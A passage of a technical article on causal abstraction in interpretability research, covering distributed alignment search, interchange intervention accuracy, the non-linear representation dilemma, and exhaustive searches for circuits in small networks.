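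| What the component carries | Object network | Sentence network |
|---|---|---|
| Both variables of the algorithm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One relation only | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one object or word | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| That identity, within the relation's subspace | 0.51 | 0.98 |

In the object network, the relation's subspace doesn't seem to hold an object's identity, since 0.51 is close to chance. In the sentence network, the relation between the two words splits almost perfectly into their identities. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent encoding of the relation was a "data structure" holding both words.

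A variation on our adding network shows that a perfect score may not reveal this difference. Suppose a network has three hidden units that hold a, b and c, and its output is their sum. Copying the first two units together always has the same effect as copying S, so IIA is 100%. The algorithm is a correct abstraction, but no hidden unit computes a + b, because the network keeps the two numbers separate until the output. If "carrying S" means that the network has already combined a and b, IIA can't establish this without a further test like the second rotation.

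DAS found structure that searches over whole units missed. In the object network's first layer, the best score those searches reached for both relations was 0.60 with a group of neighbouring units and 0.73 with the choice of units closest to the learned rotation. However, the DAS scores come from the pairs used in training, and each is the best of three runs. This is a bigger concern for the sentence network, where the rotation matrix has 589,824 entries and the training sets had at most 24,000 examples.

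As a control, the researchers ran DAS on object networks with random weights, which performed the task at chance. DAS couldn't raise IIA when the hidden layer was small, but IIA rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. In a wide enough network, DAS can find directions that affect the output in the desired way even though the network has learned nothing.

### Boundless DAS on Alpaca

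DAS makes the researcher choose the number of dimensions for each concept. With 1,024 dimensions, a full search would in principle mean 1,024 separate runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) solved this problem in *Interpretability at Scale* with a version called Boundless DAS, which learns where each concept's block of coordinates begins and ends. Each rotated coordinate has a weight m between 0 and 1, and the exchange computes

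new coordinate = (1 − m) × base value + m × source value.

Each weight is close to 1 inside the concept's block and close to 0 outside it. The edges of the block are gradual at first, so gradient descent can move them, and they sharpen during training. For the final test, every weight is exactly 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked the model to say yes only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four algorithms, all of which would solve the task perfectly:

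- *Lower bound*: one variable records whether the amount is above the lower bound.
- *Both bounds*: two variables record whether the amount is above the lower bound and below the upper bound.
- *Midpoint*: one variable holds the midpoint of the range, from which the algorithm measures the amount's distance.
- *Whole range*: one variable holds both bounds, and the algorithm compares the amount with them at the end.

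| Algorithm | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole range | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The baselines differ because the exchanges change the correct answer more often under some algorithms than others. The IIA of 0.72 is only 0.12 above its baseline, while the algorithms that check the bounds are 0.36 to 0.40 above theirs. These IIAs are the highest over all tested layers and tokens, and the researchers kept the best of three runs for each combination of layer and token, so the figures are probably somewhat high. Each successfully located variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

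The transfer tests are better evidence than the scores alone. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the lower bound using the range $5.49 to $8.49, then used it unchanged for $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. Rotations learned for both bounds still reached an IIA of 0.83 after they added irrelevant text to the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". With the new answer words, scores dropped mainly for the last token in the top layers. This suggests the model combines the result with the required wording only near the end of its computation.

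Transfer tests matter because Boundless DAS can find accidental structure in a model with random weights. On an untrained model of the same size, it reached an IIA of up to 69%, when always giving the most common answer would score 66%. It could also find directions that made the model say "dog" or "give". But the same rotations scored 0% on every transfer test. Wu and colleagues expect very large models to be more prone to such accidental structure.

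On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered incorrectly, IIA still reached 0.71, and the layers and tokens with high scores were largely the same as before. Alpaca may therefore be checking the bounds internally even when it gives the wrong answer.

### What high and low scores leave open

A high IIA on new pairs shows that copying the component usually has the same effect as copying the concept, at least for inputs like those in the test. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. That seems too strong, because even testing every pair of inputs would only support what Lorenz and Tull call an interchange abstraction, which covers only values that some input produces.

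Wu and colleagues say more cautiously that an IIA of 100% identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. For example, of the two algorithms that succeeded on Alpaca, one uses a single yes-or-no variable and the other uses two. They are compatible because the first leaves the check of the upper bound to a later step.

IIA can be low even when the network carries the concept. The concept may be in another layer, or the chosen subspace may be too small to hold it. In the object network, DAS scored perfectly on both relations in the first layer but only about 50% in the third, presumably because the network had already combined them. Gradient descent can also settle on a poor rotation when a better one exists, so researchers often repeat the search. An orthogonal map may miss a concept that the network encodes non-linearly.

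The hypothesised algorithm can also be wrong in its details. If it always gives the correct answer but the network makes mistakes, the two will disagree on some exchanges even if they otherwise work in the same way. The Stanford AI Lab researchers point out that a network may also perform its task perfectly and still have an imperfect IIA, because its solution works differently from the algorithm. A low score for one algorithm gives no information about untested algorithms.

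### Changing one attribute and leaving others alone

An exchange may change more than the concept under test. Suppose we want to find where a language model carries a city's country. If we copy every activation for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris, the model may output that Paris is in Japan, as predicted, but also that people in Paris speak Japanese. The exchange would pass a test that covers only countries, even though the component carries everything the model associates with the city.

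Jing Huang and colleagues designed RAVEL, a 2024 benchmark, to detect this problem. It tests whether an exchange changes the targeted attribute of a city, such as its country, to the source's value, and whether it leaves the city's other attributes unchanged. Copying everything passes only the first test and copying nothing passes only the second, so a good score on both requires a component that separates the attributes.

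The standard DAS loss doesn't reward this separation unless the training pairs include questions about other attributes. The researcher has to decide in advance which attributes matter, and an exchange could still affect an attribute that the researcher left out. Some attributes may also be impossible to separate. If a model derives a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language, and this would count as a failure on the benchmark.

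### Comparisons on a shared benchmark

The early studies used different models and tasks, so their methods are hard to compare. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) addressed this in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five language models. One part tests methods for finding *circuits*, the components and connections that matter most for a task. The other tests methods for locating the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. In the second part, each method supplies a location in the model and a way of turning the activations there into features. The benchmark then intervenes on the features supposed to carry a concept and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

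DAS performed best at locating variables. Sparse autoencoders learn features from activations without being told which concepts to look for, and these features did no better than the original units. This counts against assuming that a feature carries a concept just because people can name it. But DAS had an advantage, because it trains on the predicted results of exchanges and the benchmark tests it on more exchanges. The result therefore doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are useless. Researchers also can't use DAS until they have a hypothesis.

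Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods with non-linear functions brought substantial improvements in locating variables. One explanation is that language models encode some concepts in ways an orthogonal map can't isolate. Another is that a more flexible map can produce the desired outputs while relying less on the network's own structure. We can't determine which is right from the benchmark score alone.

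### Averages and rare failures

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) estimates an average over a population of inputs and interventions, so a high score can hide failures that are rare or that occur only on one kind of input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues relate IIA to a form of approximate abstraction that averages errors instead of taking the worst case.

Suppose a researcher plans 300 independent tests and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

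(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the failure rate is p, the chance that 300 independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.01. So if all 300 pass, the failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. A 1% rate would still mean about 10,000 failures in a million uses, and these could all involve the same kind of input. If an unusual kind of input makes up 0.5% of the population and always causes a failure, 300 tests have a 22% chance of missing it.

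The calculation requires independent tests on pairs that were not used to train the map. The million exchanges in the study by Geiger, Lu and colleagues are not independent tests, because they reuse the same 1,000 examples. Each example appears in nearly 2,000 pairs, so one unusual example can affect many results.

The researcher must also fix the number of tests in advance. If the true failure rate is 1%, a set of 300 tests has about a 5% chance of containing no failures. A researcher who discards each set that contains a failure and tries again, up to ten sets in total, has about a 40% chance of getting a set with none. Reporting only that set would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

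### Bounds that stay valid under repeated looks

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a method for checking results as they arrive. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur. The method then computes a *confidence sequence*, which gives an interval for the average result after every test. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can check the results at any time and stop when they are good enough.

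The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. After n tests, it allows a margin of

√(log(2/δₙ) / 2n), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²).

The values of δₙ sum to 5% over all n. This version is very cautious. Even after 300 successes and no failures, the margin is 0.16, so the failure rate could be as high as 16%.

A second version gives tighter bounds by treating the tests as a series of bets. For any failure rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that failures are rarer than m. With a stake of s, a success multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + sm, and a failure multiplies it by 1 − s(1 − m). If the true failure rate is m, the bets are fair, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the money reaches $20, we can therefore reject m.

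Asiaee's method adjusts the stake as results come in, up to a limit of 1/2. As a rough approximation, suppose the gambler always stakes 1/2. After 300 successes, the money has grown to (1 + m/2)³⁰⁰, which is at least $20 for every m above about 2%, so we can rule out failure rates above that level. A single planned check would rule out rates above 1%, but the looser bound seems a small disadvantage given that we can look at the results at any time.

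Asiaee tested both versions on a network that recognises handwritten digits and several simplified copies of it. Each test exchanged the activations of randomly chosen hidden units between two images, in both the original network and a copy, and compared the two networks' predictions. One copy kept the 256 of 512 hidden units whose activations varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being exchanged, this copy's estimated IIA was 0.99. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the IIA was at least 0.90, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

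When each unit had a 50% chance of being exchanged, the same copy's IIA fell to 0.69. Both figures are correct, but they measure IIA under different exchange procedures.

Researchers who suspect a weakness can also test it more often than it occurs in the stated population. Asiaee's method corrects for this by giving those tests less weight in the average, so a test sampled at twice its population rate counts half as much. Oversampling can help to find failures, but it doesn't always reduce the number of tests needed. For the copy with an IIA of 0.99, it raised the number needed to establish the 0.90 threshold from 64 to 131.

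Asiaee also ran simulations to check how often the intervals contained the true value. The simpler version's intervals always did. The betting version's intervals did 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the set-up. Asiaee describes this as at or above the intended level, but 93% is below the 95% used in the other experiments. Sampling error could explain the gap, since each figure comes from 500 runs.

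These bounds cover only uncertainty about the average. Asiaee distinguishes this uncertainty from identification, which is whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure. Two incompatible algorithms could both have a high IIA with a narrow interval, and more tests of the same kind might never distinguish them.

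## The proof that an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

DAS uses orthogonal maps, which may miss concepts that a network encodes non-linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require orthogonal maps, so one could search among all invertible maps for one that works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, then under five assumptions, every algorithm that gives the right answers on a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. Passing the test is then almost no evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

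### A network that copies one of its inputs

A very small network shows how this can happen. It has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. Its hidden units are u = p and v = q, and its output is u, so all it does is copy p. Compare it with the algorithm

T = p XOR q,  y = T XOR q.

The second XOR cancels the first, so y always equals p. The algorithm gives the right answers but uses more steps than it needs. We want to know whether any component of the network carries T.

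There are 16 ordered pairs of base and source inputs. Copying u, v or both units from the source gives the output that the algorithm predicts on only 8 of them. But suppose we first relabel the hidden states by

(u, v) → (u XOR v, v).

This swaps the states (0, 1) and (1, 1) and leaves the other two unchanged. The first new coordinate equals T on every input. To exchange T, we relabel both hidden states, copy the first coordinate from the source to the base, and apply the same relabelling to the result, which restores the original labels because the relabelling is its own inverse.

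| | First exchange | Second exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Base input (p, q) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Source input (p, q) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| T on the source | 0 | 1 |
| Algorithm's prediction | 0 XOR 0 = 0 | 1 XOR 0 = 1 |
| Base state after relabelling | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Source state after relabelling | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| State after copying the first coordinate | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| State after relabelling back | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
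| Network's output | 0 | 1 |

Both exchanges match the prediction, as do the other 14. But the network doesn't compute XOR; the relabelling computes one XOR when it is applied and another when it is inverted. The exchanges therefore test the network and the relabelling together.

No linear map can do this. Under a linear map, an exchange changes the output by an amount that depends only on the difference between the source and base states. That difference is (0, 1) in both exchanges, so the output must change by the same amount both times. But the algorithm requires the output to fall from 1 to 0 in the first exchange and rise from 0 to 1 in the second. If we round the output to 0 or 1, the best linear maps get 12 of the 16 pairs right.

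A smooth map can make the same swap by twisting the region around the two states through half a turn, so the problem isn't that the relabelling is abrupt. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a similar case, in which a circuit computes its final answer in a single step and then copies it to the output. Relabelling two of its variables turns it into a circuit that computes two intermediate results and then combines them. They count this as a legitimate way to divide the same system into different variables, which leaves open which divisions we should accept as explanations.

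### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns what Sutter and colleagues call an *input-restricted distributed abstraction*. *Distributed* means that the abstraction allows any invertible change of coordinates within each layer. *Input-restricted* means that an intervention may set a variable only to a value it takes on some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind. In the copying network, we may set the coordinate for T to 0 or 1 but not to 0.37.

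Exchange experiments test this kind of abstraction, so the theorem applies to the evidence researchers collect. The map cannot change the inputs or how we read the network's answer, so it is unrestricted only in the hidden layers.

The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
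3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
4. The network has enough layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and each layer has at least one unit to spare.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The first assumption holds for text and for images of a fixed size. It fails for a network whose inputs can be any real numbers, including the network in Sutter and colleagues' first experiment. A physical computer can store only finitely many inputs, but it can also store only finitely many activations, and the proof needs infinitely many. The theorem therefore describes an idealised network.

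The second assumption is the most likely to fail. Network 1 violates it, since its hidden units keep only the sum of a and b. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies it with probability 1. Two inputs could collide only if some weight took exactly one particular value, which has probability zero, and there are only countably many pairs of inputs. That proof doesn't cover training, which might merge inputs that the task treats alike. For one small trained network, the researchers ran 1.28 million random inputs and found no collisions, and ten repetitions gave the same result.

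Language models may violate the third assumption, because they choose among many thousands of tokens using vectors with far fewer dimensions. As a result, there may be some tokens that no activations can make the most probable. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Grivas and colleagues suggesting that such tokens are rare in practice. The fourth assumption rules out algorithms with more consecutive steps than the network has layers, which is a mild restriction for large models. The fifth is unavoidable, because the algorithm and the network must agree when nobody intervenes.

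### How the proof works

The proof builds the map layer by layer. For a single variable T in a single layer, the main steps are:

1. List the activation states that the layer can reach. There are only countably many, so we can give each one new coordinates such that no two states share a value in any coordinate.
2. Since no layer loses information, each coordinate by itself now identifies the input. The coordinate assigned to T therefore determines the value of T, and the spare coordinate also identifies the input.
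3. Exchange the coordinate for T between two different inputs. The result combines one coordinate from the source with the rest from the base, which no single input would produce. This combination identifies both inputs, so it determines the answer that the algorithm predicts.
4. By the third assumption, some activation state gives that answer. So do uncountably many states close to it, because a small enough change doesn't alter which answer the network prefers. Pick one that is not yet in use, and define the inverse map so that it sends the new combination there.
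5. Extend the map to all the remaining states so that it is invertible everywhere.

Every exchange then succeeds because we chose a state with the right answer as its result. The map is effectively a lookup table. With 1,000 inputs and one variable, it needs an entry for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs of different inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

The location of T is also arbitrary, because we choose its coordinate before building the map, and any coordinate in a suitable layer would do. Zaghw and colleagues make the related point that agreement under interventions isn't enough to determine where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

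The proof shows that a map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it. The proof uses complete knowledge of how the network responds to every activation state, while a researcher has only a limited set of exchanges. Whether flexible maps cause trouble under those conditions is an empirical question.

### Equality tasks with more flexible maps

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the object-comparison experiment from the original DAS study. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and a test accuracy above 99%.

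The researchers compared three kinds of map. The *identity map* leaves the activations alone, so a variable has to correspond to a group of units. The *linear map* is the orthogonal map used in DAS. The *non-linear map* is a reversible residual network, a neural network in which every step can be undone exactly. Adding layers or widening them makes it more flexible. They trained each map on 1.28 million exchanges and reported its scores on 10,000 new ones.

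The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, IIA for the two equality relations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With the non-linear map, IIA was almost perfect in every layer. The drop with the linear map had suggested that the network combines the two relations by the third layer, but someone using only the non-linear map would see no sign of this.

The most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights, which could not do the task. As the networks were trained, simpler maps also began to score well.

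For one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and later compares it with the second, IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps. This seems to conflict with the theorem, but Sutter and colleagues concluded that the non-linear map was not flexible enough. When they trained it on all 1.28 million exchanges, its IIA on those same exchanges was at most 55%, but when they trained it on only 1,000, its IIA on those rose above 99%. The states apparently still contained the information about the first object, since no two inputs produced the same state, but states with the same equality relations were very close together and hard to separate.

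This explanation is plausible. The map's limited flexibility let it memorise 1,000 exchanges but not a million, so with enough data it failed to support an algorithm that the original DAS study had also failed to find. But the same limit didn't prevent high scores on untrained networks, so limiting flexibility excludes only some false descriptions.

In the clearest test, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithms their networks would use. The task involved three comparisons, A, B and C, and the right answer was "true" if A and B both held or B and C both held. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. The other computes B and "A or C", then checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm in its second layer and another to use the second algorithm.

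With linear maps, each network had a perfect IIA for its own algorithm. The wrong algorithm scored about 0.75 on the first network and 0.65 on the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared on the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly on the second. The more flexible maps made it harder to identify the correct algorithm, which we already knew for each network.

### Language models that can't do the task

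The next experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with publicly available copies saved throughout training. The models had to complete text such as "Ana and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is Ana. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence starts with the name mentioned first or the one mentioned second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. Only the two names counted as possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

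The four models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm with the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, although less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information in them harder to extract.

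These scores can't hold for every pair of inputs. If the base and source are the same input, an exchange changes nothing under any invertible map, so the model gives its usual answer, and the exchange fails whenever that answer is wrong. A random sample of pairs will rarely include an input paired with itself, so a model that can't do the task can still have a perfect measured IIA. Researchers can check for this by reporting the model's accuracy without interventions alongside its IIA.

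The complexity of the map that was needed fell during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

| Map | IIA for the 410-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
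| Linear | Nearly perfect only at the end, roughly following the model's accuracy |

This suggests that training does make the relevant variable easier to find, and that we can see this if we limit the map. But the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

The results also depend on how well the map is trained. Across five versions of the largest model, trained from different random starting points, a non-linear map usually gave a perfect alignment. It failed for one version even though that model had learned the task, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map. In some runs, IIA stayed low for a long time and then suddenly jumped, so a low score may mean only that the map's training was stopped too early.

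### Whether a map works on new kinds of input

The test sentences in these experiments were new, but their names also appeared in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still had a perfect IIA, and the linear map's IIA was reasonably high. The map for the untrained model had apparently relied on particular names, while the map for the trained model used something that applied to names in general.

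The best answer to the theorem so far is to require a map to work on inputs that differ enough from the training data that an overfitted map should fail. The transfer tests on Alpaca support this idea, since rotations learned on an untrained model failed all of them. Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about computation and representation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

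But the experiment with new names covers only one task and one model size, and "different enough" has no general definition. In the equality task, maps for untrained networks scored over 80% on objects that weren't in the training set, because those objects came from the same distribution as the training objects. So a held-out test set isn't enough if it only contains more data of the same kind. The researcher has to choose a change that would break a memorised map but not a genuine mechanism, such as the switch to new names.

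Passing a finite set of tests also doesn't show that an algorithm will match the model on the next input. The discussion under the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an argument for this. Suppose an algorithm is a valid abstraction of a model on inputs 1 to n. We can build a second model that gives the same results on those inputs but produces an answer on input n + 1 that the algorithm can't match. Observations on the first n inputs can't distinguish the two models. This is the ordinary problem of induction, and ruling out the second model requires an assumption about which models are plausible. For a trained network, we can at least inspect the weights and choose test inputs that seem likely to expose a difference.

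### Limiting or pricing the complexity of the map

Another response is to restrict the map. If we allow only linear maps, neither the general proof nor the relabelling of the copying network still works. But some networks seem to encode concepts non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss such concepts, while one who allows any map may find concepts that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

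Researchers who use probes have faced a similar choice for years. If no layer loses information about the input, an unrestricted probe can recover every property of the input from every layer, so its success is trivial. Interventions test whether the network uses the information, but the theorem shows that they avoid this problem only if we limit the map. If the network can also produce every answer from every layer, an unrestricted map can make any coordinate appear to carry any variable.

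The debate about probes produced several proposals but no agreement. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed the control tasks with random labels. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that a simpler probe may underestimate how much information is present, and in separate work that year they proposed reporting the best accuracy at each level of complexity. Also in 2020, Voita and Titov proposed penalising complexity through *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise many labels gets a worse score, even if it becomes perfectly accurate.

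Researchers could apply all of these to alignment maps, and Arora and colleagues did so with control tasks in 2024. A curve of IIA against map complexity would have separated the trained and untrained versions of the largest Pythia model, because a simple map scored well only on the trained one. But the curve doesn't determine how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Any measure of complexity also favours some encodings over others. For example, a circular encoding is simple if the map can use angles and complicated if it can only use straight lines. Choosing a measure therefore means assuming something about how networks encode concepts, which is part of what researchers want to discover.

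Sutter and colleagues are inclined to think that the largest model's encoding is linear, because the linear map followed that model's performance most closely, but they say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They recommend choosing the map case by case, using a linear one where there is some reason to expect a linear encoding and otherwise examining the trade-off between accuracy and complexity.

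A different proposal restricts the algorithms instead of the maps. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, recommends taking hypotheses from established linguistic theory, such as rules about how sounds change or how words in a sentence depend on each other. This would stop researchers from searching through arbitrary algorithms until one fits, but a flexible map could still fit a sensible algorithm to a network that doesn't use it. The algorithm for the sentences about two names was sensible, yet it fitted models with random weights.

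Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove every false positive either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) obtained linear maps that linked directions the model appeared to use independently.

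## Exhaustive searches of small networks

The triviality theorem proves that false descriptions exist for idealised networks if the maps are flexible enough. It doesn't give the number of rival explanations an ordinary trained network has under simpler criteria. Nobody can count them in a large network because there are too many candidates to check. But a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has only 18 connections, so a computer can test all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets of them.

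Maxime Méloux and three colleagues ran searches of this kind in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained networks on logic gates such as AND and XOR, which take two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. They then searched in two different orders for explanations of how each network computes its gate.

The first order starts from a *circuit*, which here means some of the network's units and connections:

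1. Remove everything outside the circuit and check whether the rest still gives the right answer on all the test data.
2. For each circuit that passes, find a logic gate that fits each unit's activations. A unit fits AND, for instance, if some threshold separates its activations on (1, 1) from its activations on the other inputs.

The other order starts from an algorithm, as DAS does:

1. List the formulas that compute the gate from AND, OR and NOT. For XOR there are 56 with at most three levels.
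2. For each formula, try assigning its intermediate steps to every possible group of units, and keep the assignments with an IIA of 100%.

The assignments use whole units, without rotations or non-linear maps, so the results don't depend on a flexible map. Méloux and colleagues give full counts for two networks trained on XOR, each with three units per hidden layer.

| | First network | Second network |
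|---|---|---|
| Circuits that pass | 85 | 59 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Algorithms tested | 2 | 56 |
| Algorithms that fit | 2 | 4 |
| Ways to place them in the network | 159 | 12 |

These counts make the explanations look more varied than they are. If a circuit contains six connections that make no difference, alone or together, each can be included or left out, which gives 64 circuits with the same mechanism. The four algorithms that fit the second network are also similar, because they all depend on whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. One is "A or B, and not both". Another is "not (both or neither)", which has the same two intermediate steps in the same units, but with their labels reversed. The other two add a redundant step.

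### Network size and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many more networks, with two to five units in each hidden layer. From the smallest networks to the largest, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Some growth is unavoidable because larger networks have more subsets of connections, about a trillion with five units per layer.

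Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare for each gate. The effect stopped at four gates. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms slightly. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. It made no significant difference to the algorithms or their placements. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so better training may reduce the ambiguity but is unlikely to eliminate it.

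### Which kinds of ambiguity matter for a concept

The searches found four kinds of ambiguity: several circuits for one behaviour, several interpretations of one circuit, several algorithms for one network, and several places in the network for one algorithm. Not all of them threaten the claim that a component carries a concept.

Multiple interpretations of one circuit most directly challenge the claim that a unit carries a particular concept, because they can assign different concepts to the same unit. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in the second network. One hidden unit computes "not both" in half of them, with a threshold of −0.003, and "neither" in the other half, with a threshold of 0.321.

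A network built by hand shows how this can happen, and how exchanges can help. It has three hidden units:

u = 1 if A or B is 1, and 0 otherwise
v = A + B
w = the same as u

The output is 1 if u + w − v is greater than 1/2. This sum is 0 for inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network computes XOR.

A threshold between 0 and 1 makes v fit "at least one input is 1", and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it fit "both inputs are 1". Exchanges can distinguish these interpretations. On the base input (1, 0), copying in a v of 0 or 1 leaves the output at 1, while copying in a v of 2 changes it to 0. No base input gives different outputs for v = 0 and v = 1, so the unit affects the output only through whether both inputs are 1. The search for interpretations didn't include exchanges, so some of the 114,230 interpretations might fail this test.

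Units u and w can each stand for "A or B" in the algorithm "A or B, and not both", so the algorithm has more than one possible location in the network. If u stands for "A or B" and v for "not both", IIA is 100% for each. It is also 100% if w stands for "A or B" instead. Copying either u or w from (1, 0) into (0, 0) changes the output to 1, as the algorithm predicts. It is therefore correct to say that u carries "A or B", but wrong to say that only u does. The second network in the table also has two hidden units that can each stand for "A or B".

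Finding several algorithms that fit one network is a problem only if they give conflicting accounts of what a component does. Two algorithms don't conflict in this way if one just reverses the other's labels or leaves a check to a later step, as one of the Alpaca algorithms did. Finding several circuits for one behaviour casts doubt on a different claim, that only certain units are responsible for the behaviour. A circuit has to be interpreted before it can be matched to a concept.

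### Stricter criteria

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Sparsity also has more than one meaning. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes between the smallest circuit in the whole network and a circuit that would fail if we removed any part of it, which isn't necessarily the smallest.

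*Certified Circuits* (2026) focuses on stability, because a discovered circuit can change substantially when researchers replace their examples with equivalent ones. A stable method would make results easier to repeat, but it could still return the same one of 85 circuits every time.

Méloux and colleagues see more promise in a requirement from causal abstraction that an explanation must justify leaving out any component. In the network built by hand, this rules out the claim that u alone carries "A or B", because changing w also changes the output. Treating u and w as one group solves the problem, and exchanges of the whole group always give the predicted output. But an intervention that sets u to 1 and w to 0 gives an output of 1 on (0, 0) and 0 on (1, 0). "Not both" is true of both inputs, so no single value of "A or B" can explain the two outputs. A criterion that includes such mixed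 settings would reject the algorithm altogether, so although stricter criteria can leave a single explanation, they can also leave none.

We could instead accept several explanations if they predict the network's behaviour equally well, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. This is reasonable if the goal is to predict or control the output, but it doesn't help determine which of two concepts a unit carries.

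### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks share an interpretation, without first identifying it. An *implementation* of an interpretation is any low-level model that the interpretation correctly abstracts, given a set of allowed alignments. Two interpretations are *equivalent* if they have the same implementations. With this definition, they don't have to choose a single circuit for each interpretation.

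The definition also has an approximate version, in which the distance between two interpretations is the largest distance from any implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other. *Interpretive compression* is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. It is zero for a complete description of a circuit, which has only one implementation, and as large as possible for a description that gives only inputs and outputs, because such a description has a huge number of implementations.

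The definition requires a fixed level of detail because, if we could choose any level, all networks with the same behaviour would count as equivalent. Given any two circuits that compute the same outputs, we could build a larger network that runs both in parallel and averages the results, and both circuits would be correct abstractions of that network.

Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a procedure called *Congruity*:

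1. Make a variant of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. For each network, check whether its activations are at least as similar to its own variant's as to the other network's. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat this n times, and let s be the number of times that the answer is yes.
4. Compute 1 − |s/n − 1|.

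Each round has two comparisons. If the network's own variant wins half of them, s/n is 1 and the score is 1, so the procedure can't distinguish between the networks. If it wins 90%, s/n is 1.8 and the score is 0.2.

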